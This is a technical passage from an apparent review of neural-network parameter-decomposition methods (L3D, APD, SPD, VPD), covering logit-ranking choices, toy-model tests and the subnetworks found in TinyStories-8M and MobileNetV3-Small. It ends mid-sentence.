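It also depends on whether they ranked changes in logits or in probabilities. This is unclear because they say that the models output probabilities but call the ranked outputs logits. The difference matters because a ranking of changes in probability would rarely put a meaningless fragment ahead of a plausible word.

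Judging by their published lists, Chrisman and colleagues probably used logits rather than probabilities, although logarithms of probabilities could have produced similar lists. For one subnetwork, all five top texts end in "Once upon a". The affected logits include "week" and "few" for all five texts but never "time", which a model trained on children's stories must give a probability of almost 1. Since probabilities add up to 1, any overall gain by the other tokens would have to come mostly from "time", which would put it at or near the top of the list. "Time" could be missing only if the other tokens' gains and losses nearly canceled in all five texts, which is unlikely.

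### Other ways to rank the logits

One remedy is to centre the logit changes by subtracting their average. If the average gives each token a weight equal to its probability, the result is the rate at which the logarithm of each probability changes. Multiplying this by the token's probability gives the rate at which the probability itself changes. If the rate of change of logit $m$ is $z'_m$, the formulas are

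$$(\ln p_m)'=z'_m-\sum_j p_j z'_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad p'_m=p_m\Big(z'_m-\sum_j p_j z'_j\Big)$$

The table applies them to the subnetwork that changes the four logits at rates of $(1,0,0,3)$.

| What the ranking measures | Token 1 (p = 0.7) | Token 2 (p = 0.2) | Token 3 (p = 0.1) | Token 4 (p = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Change in log-probability | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.30 |
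| Change in probability | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 | 0.0002 |

Centring would fix the problem with the subnetwork that raises all logits equally by giving each logit a score of zero, but it would leave the improbable fourth token at the top. Centring on an unweighted average would give different results. If thousands of improbable logits all fell by 2 while the plausible ones stayed the same, the average change would be close to −2. After centring, the plausible tokens would seem to rise by 2, although their probabilities would hardly have changed.

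Ranking by the change in probability correctly puts the first token at the top. It also shows that the second and third tokens become less likely, even though their logits don't move. However, this measure works badly when a token's probability is near 1. At 0.999, raising the token's logit at a rate of 1 raises its probability at a rate of only about 0.001. A subnetwork could be the main reason the probability is so high and still score near zero. The score can also miss a token whose probability is low only because the subnetwork suppresses it.

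Multiplying each logit change by its entry in the divergence gradient does not give a unique way to divide the change in divergence among the tokens, because the result depends on whether the logit changes are centred. With the raw changes, the first token contributes the full 0.6. With the centred changes, the first three tokens contribute 0.18, −0.07 and 0.49, which also add up to 0.6.

Whichever measure a researcher uses, the list should include the sign of each change. Chrisman and colleagues rank by absolute value and print only the tokens, so a reader can't tell whether two tokens on a list rise together or one replaces the other. A subnetwork's overall sign is arbitrary, but if "hand" and "head" move in opposite directions, they still do when the subnetwork is reversed. Signed changes in probability seem the best default, with centred logit changes as a check when the model is nearly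 certain of its prediction.

### Two meanings of "active" in VPD

VPD's users also have to choose what to rank. Bushnaq and colleagues use two definitions of an active subcomponent. One is causal importance, which estimates how far the output depends on the subcomponent. The other is subcomponent activation:

$$a=\|u\|\,v^\top\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the vector of activations that enters the matrix, $v$ is the subcomponent's reading direction and $u$ is its writing direction. The formula includes the length of $u$ because doubling $u$ and halving $v$ would leave the subcomponent unchanged but halve the dot product. The activation's absolute value is the length of the vector the subcomponent writes. In the worked example from the beginning, the subcomponent that reads along $(1,1)$ and writes along $(2,1)$ turns the input $(1,1)$ into $(4,2)$. Its activation is $2\times\sqrt5\approx4.47$,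 which is the length of $(4,2)$.

A subcomponent's activation depends only on the subcomponent and the numbers entering its matrix, while its causal importance also depends on what the rest of the network does with its output. A subcomponent that writes a large vector is active, but it is not causally important if later computations ignore or suppress that vector. Bushnaq and colleagues expect many such cases in a network with superposition, because its parts respond to more inputs than they are needed for.

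One example is a subcomponent that responds to copula verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems", which link a subject to a description. It has a high activation on most of these verbs, but it is usually causally important only when the verb follows "it", "there", "here" or a related word. For instance, it is important in "it was announced that" and "There is a theorem", but not in "the challenge is enormous". It also tends to be unimportant after "he", "she" and "they", with some exceptions.

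The reason lies in how attention works. The subcomponent belongs to the query matrix of the model's second attention layer. At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with keys from that position and earlier ones, and a better match draws more attention. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a head's score is a sum of contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents. For a verb at position $t$ and an earlier word at position $s$, each contribution is a product of three factors:

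$$(v_q^\top\varphi_t)\;(u_q^\top R\,u_k)\;(v_k^\top\varphi_s)$$

The first factor measures how strongly the query subcomponent responds to the verb, and the last measures how strongly the key subcomponent responds to the earlier word. The middle factor measures how well their writing directions match within that head, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two words. If the factors are 4, 0.5 and 3, the pair adds 6 to the attention score. If the key subcomponent doesn't respond to any earlier word, the last factor is zero and the pair adds nothing, even if the query subcomponent responds strongly to the verb.

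The copula subcomponent interacts strongly with two key subcomponents. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The interactions are strongest in one attention head, weaker in a second and negligible in the other four. When a sentence contains "there is", the verb's query matches the key at "there", so the head attends to that word. When it contains "she is", the query may have no matching key, which would explain why removing the copula subcomponent makes little difference.

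The mechanism is not very precise. It often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and it treats "it is" much the same whether "it" refers to an object, as in "It is mine", or to nothing in particular, as in "It is unusual". Bushnaq and colleagues base their account on example texts and interaction strengths, and don't count how often the pattern holds. Still, the weights provide a reason for the pattern, which makes the account more convincing than the examples alone would.

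Someone who ranked texts by this subcomponent's activation would probably label it "forms of *to be* and similar verbs". Ranking them by causal importance would suggest a narrower label, such as "*it is* and *there is*". Both labels are correct, but the first describes what the subcomponent responds to and the second describes when the model's output depends on it. L3D's impact score should behave more like causal importance here, because it depends on the final output. If no key matches the query, a small change in the query weights will also have little effect on the prediction. But impact measures only sensitivity to small changes, so it could miss a part whose removal would change the prediction.

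Even with causal importance, the choice of which examples to count affects how coherent a subcomponent looks. Bushnaq and colleagues measured coherence with an odd-one-out test like the one Cao and colleagues used, and found that scores improved greatly when they ignored importances below 0.1. They consider this cutoff reasonable because it raises the decomposed model's loss by only about 0.01. With the cutoff, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained to imitate each layer and better than transcoders trained to reproduce the final output. These scores are far better than the result Cao and colleagues got for VPD on one matrix of a much larger model.

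## Tests on toy models with known parts

Researchers have also tried these methods on toy models, which are tiny networks trained on tasks so simple that the right parts seem obvious in advance. If a network has learned to copy five unrelated inputs, for example, a good decomposition should have one part for each input. Researchers run these tests because neither a coherent list of top tokens nor accurate reconstruction proves that a subnetwork is a real part of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues call accurate reconstruction necessary but not sufficient.

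### L3D on overlapping features and circuits

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four toy models. Each input is nonzero only about 5% of the time, so most samples involve few or no computations.

Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on the superposition autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. They set L3D to find five subnetworks, each with a rank of 1 in each matrix. Each subnetwork encoded and decoded a single input, and its encoding direction was almost parallel to the autoencoder's own encoding direction for that input.

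The reconstruction error was 19%, or about 3.6% of the squared length. Chrisman and colleagues link it to interference between inputs that are active together. If inputs 1 and 2 are both active, they pass through the same two hidden numbers, so the gradient for the weights that produce output 1 includes a contribution from input 2. Neither a subnetwork for input 1 alone nor one for input 2 alone contains this contribution. With five inputs that are each active 5% of the time, about a tenth of the samples with any active input have more than one.

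The subnetworks in this model don't overlap, even though the features do, because each input has its own weights into and out of the hidden layer. To test circuit superposition, where subnetworks share weights, Chrisman and colleagues trained a second model to output linear combinations of its inputs, $X\mapsto AX$. The entries of $A$ are random numbers between 0 and 3, and the model has ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs. Every input affects every output, so all ten inputs share the weights leading to each output.

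L3D found ten subnetworks, each strongly tied to one input, with an error of 6.4%. Chrisman and colleagues checked the contents of each subnetwork by multiplying the weights along its main path, which should give the entries of $A$ up to a constant factor. The products matched the true entries with an $r^2$ of 0.92, which is good evidence that the subnetworks contain the right computations and don't just respond to the right inputs.

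Chrisman and colleagues expect errors to shrink in larger networks, which have room for more almost-orthogonal directions. The drop from 19% to 6.4% is consistent with this, but the average number of subnetworks L3D keeps per sample also differs between the two cases. With $k=0.1$, it keeps one when there are ten subnetworks and half of one when there are five.

### L3D on groups of inputs and on squares

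Chrisman and colleagues used a third model to test whether L3D could find parts with a rank above 1. The model has 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group are always active or inactive together, so each group's computation should have a rank of 5. They allowed eight subnetworks. Two ended up dead, and the other six matched the six groups. Without the spare subnetworks, training often got stuck at a poor solution.

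Subnetworks of rank 1 rebuilt the gradients nearly as well as those of rank 5, possibly in part because all the inputs are positive. For five independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, 80% of the average squared length lies along the single direction in which all five are equal, so a rank-1 subnetwork that responds to this direction captures most of what the group does. If so, the experiment is good evidence that L3D can find the groups but weak evidence that it can recover all five dimensions of a computation.

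The first three models are linear apart from a ReLU, so gradients should predict the effects of weight changes well. The fourth, a harder test, squares each of five inputs using four hidden layers of ten neurons and GELU, a smooth activation function. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but with an error of 32%.

Chrisman and colleagues blame much of this error on the small value of $k$. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the superposition autoencoder had the same $k$ and the same number of subnetworks but a much lower error. The rank-2 limit they set for this model may also have contributed.

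They also tried 3, 5, 10 and 15 subnetworks of rank 1. With three, L3D still found subnetworks for single inputs but could cover only three of the five inputs. Using more subnetworks reduced the error, and the subnetworks remained specific to one input, although a few more of them were dead. It is hard to tell why the error fell, because going from 3 to 15 subnetworks also raises the average number kept per sample from 0.3 to 1.5.

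### Moving the weights along a subnetwork

Chrisman and colleagues also tested whether the subnetworks remain selective when the weights move further. They moved the weights along one subnetwork at a time and measured how the outputs changed on 1,000 random inputs.

In the superposition autoencoder, moving along the subnetwork for input 1 mainly affected samples where input 1 was active. Samples with inputs that interfere with input 1 changed slightly. A large enough step switched the computation off completely.

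The squaring model is more informative because its outputs depend on the weights in a more complicated way. Moving the weights along one subnetwork again mostly changed the matching output. Large steps began to affect the other outputs too, but the matching output still changed much more. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights along two subnetworks at once, the two matching outputs changed more or less independently.

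Local gradients can therefore find directions that support large, selective edits, at least in a network with 40 hidden neurons. The task makes this easier than it would be in a language model. Squaring one number doesn't depend on squaring another, so sharing intermediate results between the two calculations would help the network little.

### APD and SPD on the superposition autoencoder

Braun and colleagues tested APD on the same kind of autoencoder, which computes

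$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

Each column of $W$ belongs to one input. When only one input is active, setting the other columns to zero barely changes the output, because the ReLU removes most of the interference. Braun and colleagues therefore expected one part per input, made up of that input's column with zeros everywhere else. These parts have rank 1 and add up to $W$. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-1 pieces, couldn't find them because it gives at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows.

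Braun and colleagues scored a decomposition by matching each column of $W$ with the part whose corresponding column was closest to it in direction. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two columns, which is 1 for identical directions, and the ratio of their lengths. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same scores in the SPD paper.

| Autoencoder | APD: cosine | APD: length ratio | SPD: cosine | SPD: length ratio |
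|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, with an identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, with an identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions, but its parts were about 7 to 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that APD's rank penalty conflicts with its objective of matching the output with few parts, and that this makes each part contain a little of the others. SPD has no rank penalty, and its parts were nearly the correct length. On the five-input model, SPD began with 20 subcomponents and shrank the 15 unnecessary ones to almost nothing. APD was brittle on that model and worked only after Braun and colleagues changed the attribution calculation.

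The last two rows of the table come from a test for feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which outputs what it receives, between the compression and reconstruction steps. In the five-input model this is a 2-by-2 matrix, so two rank-one pieces are enough, and almost every input needs both. A method biased toward ever finer parts might instead divide the matrix into one piece per input. SPD found the two rank-one pieces and five more for $W$. APD did not find the expected parts.

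This toy test is one of the most useful because part of the network has no sparse structure to find. None of Chrisman and colleagues' four models includes a comparable case.

### More functions than neurons

Braun and colleagues designed a second model to compute more functions than it has neurons, which they call compressed computation. It has to output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs using 50 hidden neurons. A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons, so the neurons only have to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. One simple solution is to use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. The trained network did better, apparently by spreading each function over several neurons.

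APD started with 130 parts, because some usually become inactive during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. These parts used much the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues then repeatedly deleted a random half of the parts. The output hardly changed when they kept the parts for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they deleted those parts too. Deleting a part that mixed two functions also made the output worse when the input for its second function was active.

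SPD split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function, and matched the original weights more closely than APD had. The close match is more convincing than the number of subcomponents, which isn't strong evidence because SPD started with 100 per matrix and couldn't have found more.

The two methods gave different results for the weights leading out of the neurons. APD divided them into about one part per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single part of rank 50. They think SPD's result is right and that APD's error came from a poor choice of how many parts to keep. But they acknowledge that they were originally unsure of the right answer, so this comparison can't show which method is more accurate.

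SPD's decomposition also depends on the strength of its penalty on causal importance. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the penalty too strong, SPD split the output weights into roughly one piece per function, much as APD had, and when they made it too weak, many subcomponents of the input weights became active for a single input. They had good reason to reject the stronger penalty because it made the reconstruction worse. In a real network, though, the best trade-off would be harder to recognise.

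### Functions spread over several layers

Braun and colleagues also divided the 50 neurons equally between two layers to test whether APD could find computations that span both. APD found parts that used neurons in both layers, but more of them mixed two functions than in the one-layer model. SPD recovered the 100 functions in the two-layer model and also succeeded on a three-layer model with 102 functions and 51 neurons. APD worked poorly on models with more than two layers because its results depended heavily on its settings. SPD had several hundred subcomponents available in these models, so finding the right number is more impressive than in the one-layer model.

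Bushnaq and colleagues attribute SPD's advantage partly to the changes they made to fix APD's known faults. Another reason may be that APD trains only the parts selected for each sample, so a part that the attributions wrongly exclude is not improved on that sample. SPD adjusts almost every subcomponent on every sample. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

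The results for several layers also have weaknesses. They varied with the random starting point of training. In the two-layer model, the neurons contributed slightly more to the outputs in SPD's subcomponents than in the original network, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why. They also had to combine the subcomponents from different layers, which was easy only because they already knew which input each one should process.

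Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, later adapted this family of methods to find only the parts needed for chosen inputs. When tested on three of the one-layer model's 100 inputs, their method found exactly three parts in the weights leading into the neurons. Training took about 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition, and worked with as few as five subcomponents per matrix.

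### Doubts about the compressed-computation model

The compressed-computation model may not do what its designers thought. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) re-examined it in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The model represents its 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions are almost orthogonal, but not quite, so reading one input back out also picks up traces of the others. Bhagat and colleagues show that, as a result, the neurons actually learn to approximate

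$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$$

where $M$ is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the inputs together. When they removed $M$ from the task, the network did no better on sparse inputs than the simple solution that handles 50 functions and ignores the rest. Its advantage grew with the size of $M$, up to a limit. A network trained with $M$ also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. If the network had really learned to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, it should have remained better than the simple solution.

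The APD and SPD results still have some value, because the parts match the weights the network uses for each input. But the model is probably not an example of many functions packed into few neurons, which is the case parameter decomposition most needs to handle.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) may have found a better test. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, they removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. With squared errors, the network learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the others. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, which makes ignoring half the functions a poor solution, and the resulting network computed all 100 about equally well.

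They then worked out most of the mechanism by hand. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights identify the input from the set of active neurons. To check this, they placed the activity produced by one input on the neurons belonging to another. In every pair they tried, the network's strongest output was then the one for the second input. Given the sets, they could replace all the weights with a formula with three adjustable numbers, and the loss rose by only 13%. The simple solution's loss was about 28 times that of the trained network.

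Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim still can't explain the exact sizes of this network's weights, but they understand it far better than anyone understood the original. They plan to test APD and SPD on it. Until someone does, it remains unclear whether either method can recover functions that a trained network really computes in superposition.

### From toy models to language models

The toy results show that these methods can often recover sparse, independent parts from a network whose task consists of such parts. They don't establish that language models have parts of this kind. In every toy model, the researchers chose rarely active inputs and mostly unrelated functions, which are the conditions the methods assume. The researchers also knew roughly how many parts to expect and could tell when a setting was wrong.

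A language model may also use several mechanisms for the same task. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition could then reproduce the output with only some of them and miss the rest. They consider this problem far from settled, both for their own method and for full decompositions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that nobody has tested parameter decomposition on a network in which the interference between computations is known exactly. It is therefore uncertain how well these methods can separate a real computation from the side effects of others. The survey also reports that some researchers question whether mechanisms simply add together in the weights, as APD and its successors assume.

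Bushnaq and colleagues propose inserting a known part, such as an identity matrix, into a real language model and checking whether SPD recovers it as a single component. As in a toy model, researchers would know the correct form of at least one part, but the rest of the network would be as complicated as usual.

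## What the method found in a small language model

After the toy models, Chrisman and colleagues tried L3D on TinyStories-8M, a real language model that writes stories for young children. Its behaviour is therefore simple enough for a reader to follow, but nobody knows in advance which parts a decomposition should find. Their appendix lists the top texts and most affected logits for all 100 subnetworks, so readers can check the claim that most of them are interpretable.

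### The stories and the model

The model was trained on TinyStories, a dataset that Eldan and Li (2023) created to find out how small a language model can be and still write coherent English. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To vary the plots, they drew three random words for each story from a list of about 1,500 and often asked for features such as dialogue or a bad ending.

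TinyStories-8M has eight layers, according to the settings of a model derived from it (Hugging Face, *Upload GPTNeoForCausalLM*). Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* that the parameter counts in the names of TinyStories models exclude embeddings. Including embeddings, TinyStories-8M has about 20 million weights.

Models of this size write fluently but make mistakes. Eldan and Li gave one the start of a story in which a girl climbs a ladder, the ladder falls and she is stuck at the top. The model continued in good English, but it wrote that a park ranger helped her reach the top, although she was already there.

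### One attention block

Chrisman and colleagues decomposed a single attention block of about 262,000 weights, or 1.3% of the model. They chose attention because sparse autoencoders and similar methods have had difficulty with it. They wanted a middle layer because they expected subnetworks near the input to track the current token and subnetworks near the output to track the next token.

The paper is slightly unclear about which block it used. Its main text names block 7, but its appendix lists the weights of "h.4". The model's code numbers the layers from 0 to 7, so h.4 is in the middle and 7 would be the last. For the vision model, the main text gives 4 and the appendix gives 7, so the main text probably has the two numbers swapped.

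They trained L3D on 10,000 texts of 16 tokens, with the 100 subnetworks and rank limit of 25 described earlier. They say they did little tuning and chose the block and the number of subnetworks somewhat arbitrarily.

The 16-token texts limit what L3D could find. An average TinyStories story has 175 words, so each text covers less than a tenth of a story. L3D would probably miss a computation that recalls a character's name from several sentences earlier.

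The reconstruction error was 40%, higher than the errors Chrisman and colleagues report for their toy models. They suggest that 100 subnetworks may have been too few. None of the 100 was dead, though, and half had an activation fraction below 0.08.

### A stock opening, word by word

The easiest subnetworks to interpret are those for the usual openings of TinyStories stories. Finke and colleagues found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories and "a little girl named" in 17%. The table lists subnetworks for successive parts of the sentence "Once upon a time, there was a little girl named Lily". Each row covers one subnetwork and shows the end of one of its five top texts, along with the logits that change fastest there.

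| End of the text | Subnetwork | Activation fraction | Most affected logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of a story) | 34 | 0.040 | Once, The, One, L, Tom |
| Once upon | 5 | 0.107 | a, an, SEC, irled, clip |
| Once upon a | 80 | 0.012 | week, few, while, day, little |
| Once upon a time | 86 | 0.110 | there, at, in, later, it |
| a time, | 73 | 0.065 | in, a, the, they, it |
| a time, there | 43 | 0.009 | was, ixtures, accurate, yles, manship |
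| a time, there was | 45 | 0.035 | an, the, one, two, something |
| was a little | 66 | 0.064 | girl, boy, ations, ators, pots |
| there was a little girl | 95 | 0.075 | named, lived, aked, Camer, topics |
| a little girl named | 84 | 0.008 | Lily, L, Sara, Daisy, Anna |
| a little girl named Lily. | 24 | 0.063 | She, He, Max, Tim, Tom |

The top texts for subnetwork 34 look blank in the appendix, presumably because they contain only the marker between stories or a line break. The subnetwork's first logit fits a result from Finke and colleagues, who trained a one-layer model on TinyStories and measured how strongly each token promotes each possible next token, leaving attention aside. The strongest link was from the start marker to "once".

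L3D seems to have divided the opening into many small steps, each with its own subnetwork. But some of these subnetworks also matter elsewhere. The top texts for subnetwork 66 include "The little" and "And the little", which can occur anywhere in a story. Two of the five top texts for subnetwork 86 end in "One day", so it may deal with opening phrases about time in general.

The activation fractions also suggest that subnetworks have wider roles than their top texts show. A random 16-token piece covers at most about 9% of a 175-word story, so no more than about 5% of the pieces should contain "Once upon a time". L3D keeps subnetwork 5 for 10.7% of samples, so at least half of its uses must involve something else, even though all five of its top texts end in "Once upon".

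### When the expected word is missing

The lists for subnetwork 80, mentioned earlier, never include "time", although all five of its top texts end in "Once upon a". The lists for at least seven other subnetworks leave out the expected word. Those for subnetwork 45 include "an" and "the" after "there was" but not "a", and those for subnetwork 73 leave out "there" after "a time,". The top texts for subnetwork 29 end in "take care", "a lot" and similar phrases where "of" is the expected next word, but its lists never include "of".

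One possible reason is that moving the weights along these subnetworks changes the logits of all the alternatives together. Lowering every alternative's logit by 1 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the logit of "time" by 1, but lowering the alternatives would give "time" a score of zero in the ranking, even if the subnetwork were important for predicting it. The subnetwork could instead shift probability among the unlikely alternatives, as the list seems to suggest. The published lists don't show which is happening because they give neither the signs nor the sizes of the changes.

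Sometimes the expected word appears in the lists for a different subnetwork with similar texts. After "Once upon", the lists for subnetwork 5 begin with "a", while those for subnetwork 33 contain "the" and "time" but not "a". After "little girl", the lists for subnetwork 95 begin with "named", while those for subnetwork 50 contain "who" and "called". After "From that", the lists for subnetworks 0 and 81 begin with "day", while those for subnetwork 61 contain "moment", "night" and "time". L3D may have separated the usual next word from the alternatives, but it is hard to see why the model would use separate mechanisms for them.

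Many lists also combine a sensible token with strange ones. For subnetwork 59, all five texts end in "Thank" and every list begins with "you", but "ptions", "opes" and "background" keep appearing. An improbable token can rank highly without affecting the prediction. Because the same odd tokens recur across texts, they seem to be a stable side effect of moving the weights in that direction, and they are little help in working out what the subnetwork is for.

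### Several subnetworks for one pattern

Subnetworks 8, 19, 63, 65 and 97 all mostly concern the word "not" after a form of "do". Of their 25 top texts, 23 end in "do", "does" or "did", and "not" is the first logit listed for all 23. Some texts are on two subnetworks' lists. One ending in "Sara did" is listed for both 63 and 65, and one ending in "They did" is listed for both 63 and 97.

The five negation subnetworks differ slightly. Three of the texts for subnetwork 8 are apologies, such as "We are sorry, plant. We did", while most of those for subnetwork 63 have "they" as the subject. The model could have several mechanisms for negation that depend on the context. It could also have a single mechanism that L3D divided into five, much as larger activation dictionaries split features into finer ones. Or the five directions could contain a shared piece that L3D needs to reconstruct several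 kinds of gradient.

The angles between the five directions would help to decide, but Chrisman and colleagues don't report them. Moving the weights along each subnetwork would also help, by showing whether "not" becomes less likely in all 23 texts or only in those on that subnetwork's own list.

At least nine subnetworks deal with the ends of sentences, and here the division sometimes makes more sense. The texts for subnetwork 16 all end with a closing quotation mark, and the affected logits are mostly names and pronouns that could begin the next sentence. In all five texts for subnetwork 11, the most affected logit is the pronoun that began the sentence just finished. For example, it is "He" after "He has a hat and a coat." and "She" after "She thinks he is silly." To produce this pattern, the model has to use information from earlier in the text, which attention blocks provide.

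### Beyond fixed phrases

Subnetwork 21 is probably the best example of a part that does more than complete a set phrase. Its texts call for five different nouns:

| End of the text | Most affected logits |
|---|---|
| dad were hurt too. They went to the | hospital, doctor, nurse, car, pool |
| They hide the letter under the | couch, bed, sofa, table, slide |
| They could play on the | swings, beach, subway, climbers, Safari |
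| the old lady talked on the | phone, telephone, cellphone, plaza, cafeteria |
| Tim threw the | ball, balls, basketball, trash, seeds |

A shared output doesn't explain why these texts belong together, nor does it explain the group of numerical sequences that Michaud and colleagues found by clustering gradients. The subnetwork may help the model predict a noun that suits an earlier word, such as "hurt" or "threw". If so, replacing "hurt" with "hungry" should change which logits the subnetwork affects. The lists don't include such a comparison, so the subnetwork may instead respond only to "the", while other parts of the model determine the noun.

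Other subnetworks seem to handle a particular grammatical position. The texts for subnetwork 64 end in phrases such as "know what to" and "if they could", and the affected logits are for verbs such as "do", "go" and "play". The texts for subnetwork 40 mostly end in a character's name, and the affected logits are mostly for verbs, including "wanted", "said" and "was".

Several more subnetworks complete words that the tokenizer has cut in two. All the texts for subnetwork 51 end in "Tim", and the first logit is always "my", which makes "Timmy". The texts for subnetwork 91 end in fragments such as "gigg", "pudd" and "sprink", and the logits include "les" and "led". The model has to predict these endings, but they have more to do with how the tokenizer splits English than with how the model processes a story.

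### Subnetworks with several themes

Chrisman and colleagues highlight ten subnetworks in their main text and describe these examples as cherry-picked. Even among these, subnetwork 18 has two themes. Three of its texts are about someone shaking his head, and the other two end in "look at each" or "looked at each", where the next word should be "other". Both themes involve stock phrases about the body or the eyes, but it isn't obvious why they should share a mechanism.

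Subnetwork 76 has the highest activation fraction, 0.411. Four of its texts are about playing, usually in a park, and the fifth ends in "a big toy that she really wanted". The affected logits are mostly punctuation and connecting words such as "and" and "with". The subnetwork could be labeled "playing in the park" or "places where a sentence could either stop or continue". L3D keeps it so often that five texts are too few to choose between these labels.

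Other subnetworks have no clear theme. For subnetwork 82, which has a fraction of 0.261, the texts call for a verb after "It", a noun after "the swings and the", a noun after "green", another item in a list of toys and clothes, and a description of a toy car. Such a subnetwork might combine several unrelated computations or perform one that readers can't recognise from the text.

### How interpretable are the subnetworks?

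Chrisman and colleagues say that most of the 100 subnetworks correspond to a computation a person can understand, such as detecting word pairs, parts of grammar or the subject of an earlier part of a sentence. They leave readers to label the subnetworks themselves. Roughly 60 of the 100 meet a lenient standard, which requires at least four of a subnetwork's five texts to fit one pattern. A stricter reader would accept fewer, but "most" fairly describes how the lists look.

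Subnetworks that L3D keeps often are much less likely to pass. All 17 with an activation fraction below 0.05 pass, but only about six of the 21 with a fraction above 0.15 do. Those 21 account for more than 40% of all the coefficients L3D keeps, so much of the gradient's reconstruction depends on the subnetworks that are hardest to interpret.

Even the clear lists may be less impressive than they look, because the stories are so repetitive. Two texts that end in "Once upon a" give the model almost the same input, so their gradients will also be very similar if the references are comparable. Any direction that scores highly on one such text will tend to score highly on the others. Several hundred of the 10,000 texts could end this way, and a list needs only five. A random direction might therefore also get a neat list, but Chrisman and colleagues don't report lists for random directions. Later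 studies of other models used controls that could have helped here.

The score itself may also favour stock phrases. If it uses KL divergence in the same direction as the earlier example with three logits, the gradient of the divergence with respect to the logits is $p-r$, the model's probabilities minus the reference's. Suppose the reference is certain of the third token. The gradient has a length of 1.39 if the model is nearly certain of the first token, with probabilities of $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$, but 0.86 if the model is unsure, with $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$. Other things being equal, confident predictions therefore get higher impact scores, and a model trained on these stories is most confident in the middle of a familiar phrase.

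The choice of model makes interpretation easier too. Eldan and Li report that small models trained on TinyStories are substantially more interpretable than larger ones. They found attention heads with clear roles and neurons that respond to words serving the same function in a sentence. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes the data as suitable for studying simpler circuits but unlikely to produce highly intricate ones. The simplicity of the model may therefore explain the readable subnetworks as much as L3D does.

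SimpleStories, a more varied dataset by Finke and colleagues, would make a better test. They varied the themes and styles and told the language model that wrote the stories never to start two the same way. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", occurs in only 7.5% of stories. If L3D found equally clear subnetworks in a model trained on SimpleStories, repeated openings would be a much less likely explanation for them.

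The most important missing evidence is an intervention on this model. Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights along subnetworks only in toy models, so it is unknown whether any of the 100 directions can change this model's behaviour selectively. Subnetwork 84 would be a good one to test. If it helps to choose a name after "a little girl named", moving the weights far enough along it should change how often the model outputs "Lily" while leaving the rest of the story mostly unchanged.

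## What the method found in a small vision network

Chrisman and colleagues also ran L3D on MobileNetV3-Small, an image classifier designed for mobile phones, with about 2.5 million weights. They used nearly the same settings as for TinyStories-8M and split one of the classifier's middle blocks into 100 subnetworks. The reconstruction error was 23%, compared with 40% for the language model. But about 40 of the subnetworks were dead, and the researchers found many of the others harder to interpret than the language model's.

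### Inside the block

MobileNetV3-Small is a convolutional network, which represents an image as a grid with a list of numbers at each position. The first numbers in all the lists form the first channel, the second numbers form the second, and so on, so each channel maps one learned property across the image. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) introduced the design and reports that the network classifies 67.4% of ImageNet images correctly.

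The block that Chrisman and colleagues decomposed receives a 14-by-14 grid with 40 channels and processes it in four steps:

1. A pointwise convolution expands the 40 channels to 120. It multiplies the list at each position by the same 120-by-40 matrix and ignores neighbouring positions.
2. A depthwise convolution slides a separate 5-by-5 filter over each of the 120 channels. It combines neighbouring positions but never mixes channels.
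3. A squeeze-and-excitation unit makes some channels weaker across the whole image.
4. A second pointwise convolution reduces the 120 channels to 48.

Handling channels and neighbours separately saves a lot of weights. The depthwise filters have 3,000 weights, whereas an ordinary 5-by-5 convolution from 120 channels to 120 would need 360,000.

The squeeze-and-excitation unit averages each channel over the grid and passes the 120 averages through a tiny network with about 30 hidden neurons. This produces a factor between 0 and 1 for each channel, and the unit multiplies the channel by its factor. A factor of 0.2 makes a channel five times weaker at every position, so a large blue background could change how the network processes a small object in front of it. The factor is

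$$\frac{\min(\max(x+3,\,0),\,6)}{6}$$

where $x$ is the tiny network's output. Below −3 the factor is always 0, and above 3 it is always 1. The gradient is zero in both ranges, so L3D can't detect that a larger change in the unit's weights would switch a channel back on.

Batch normalization follows each of the three convolutions. It computes

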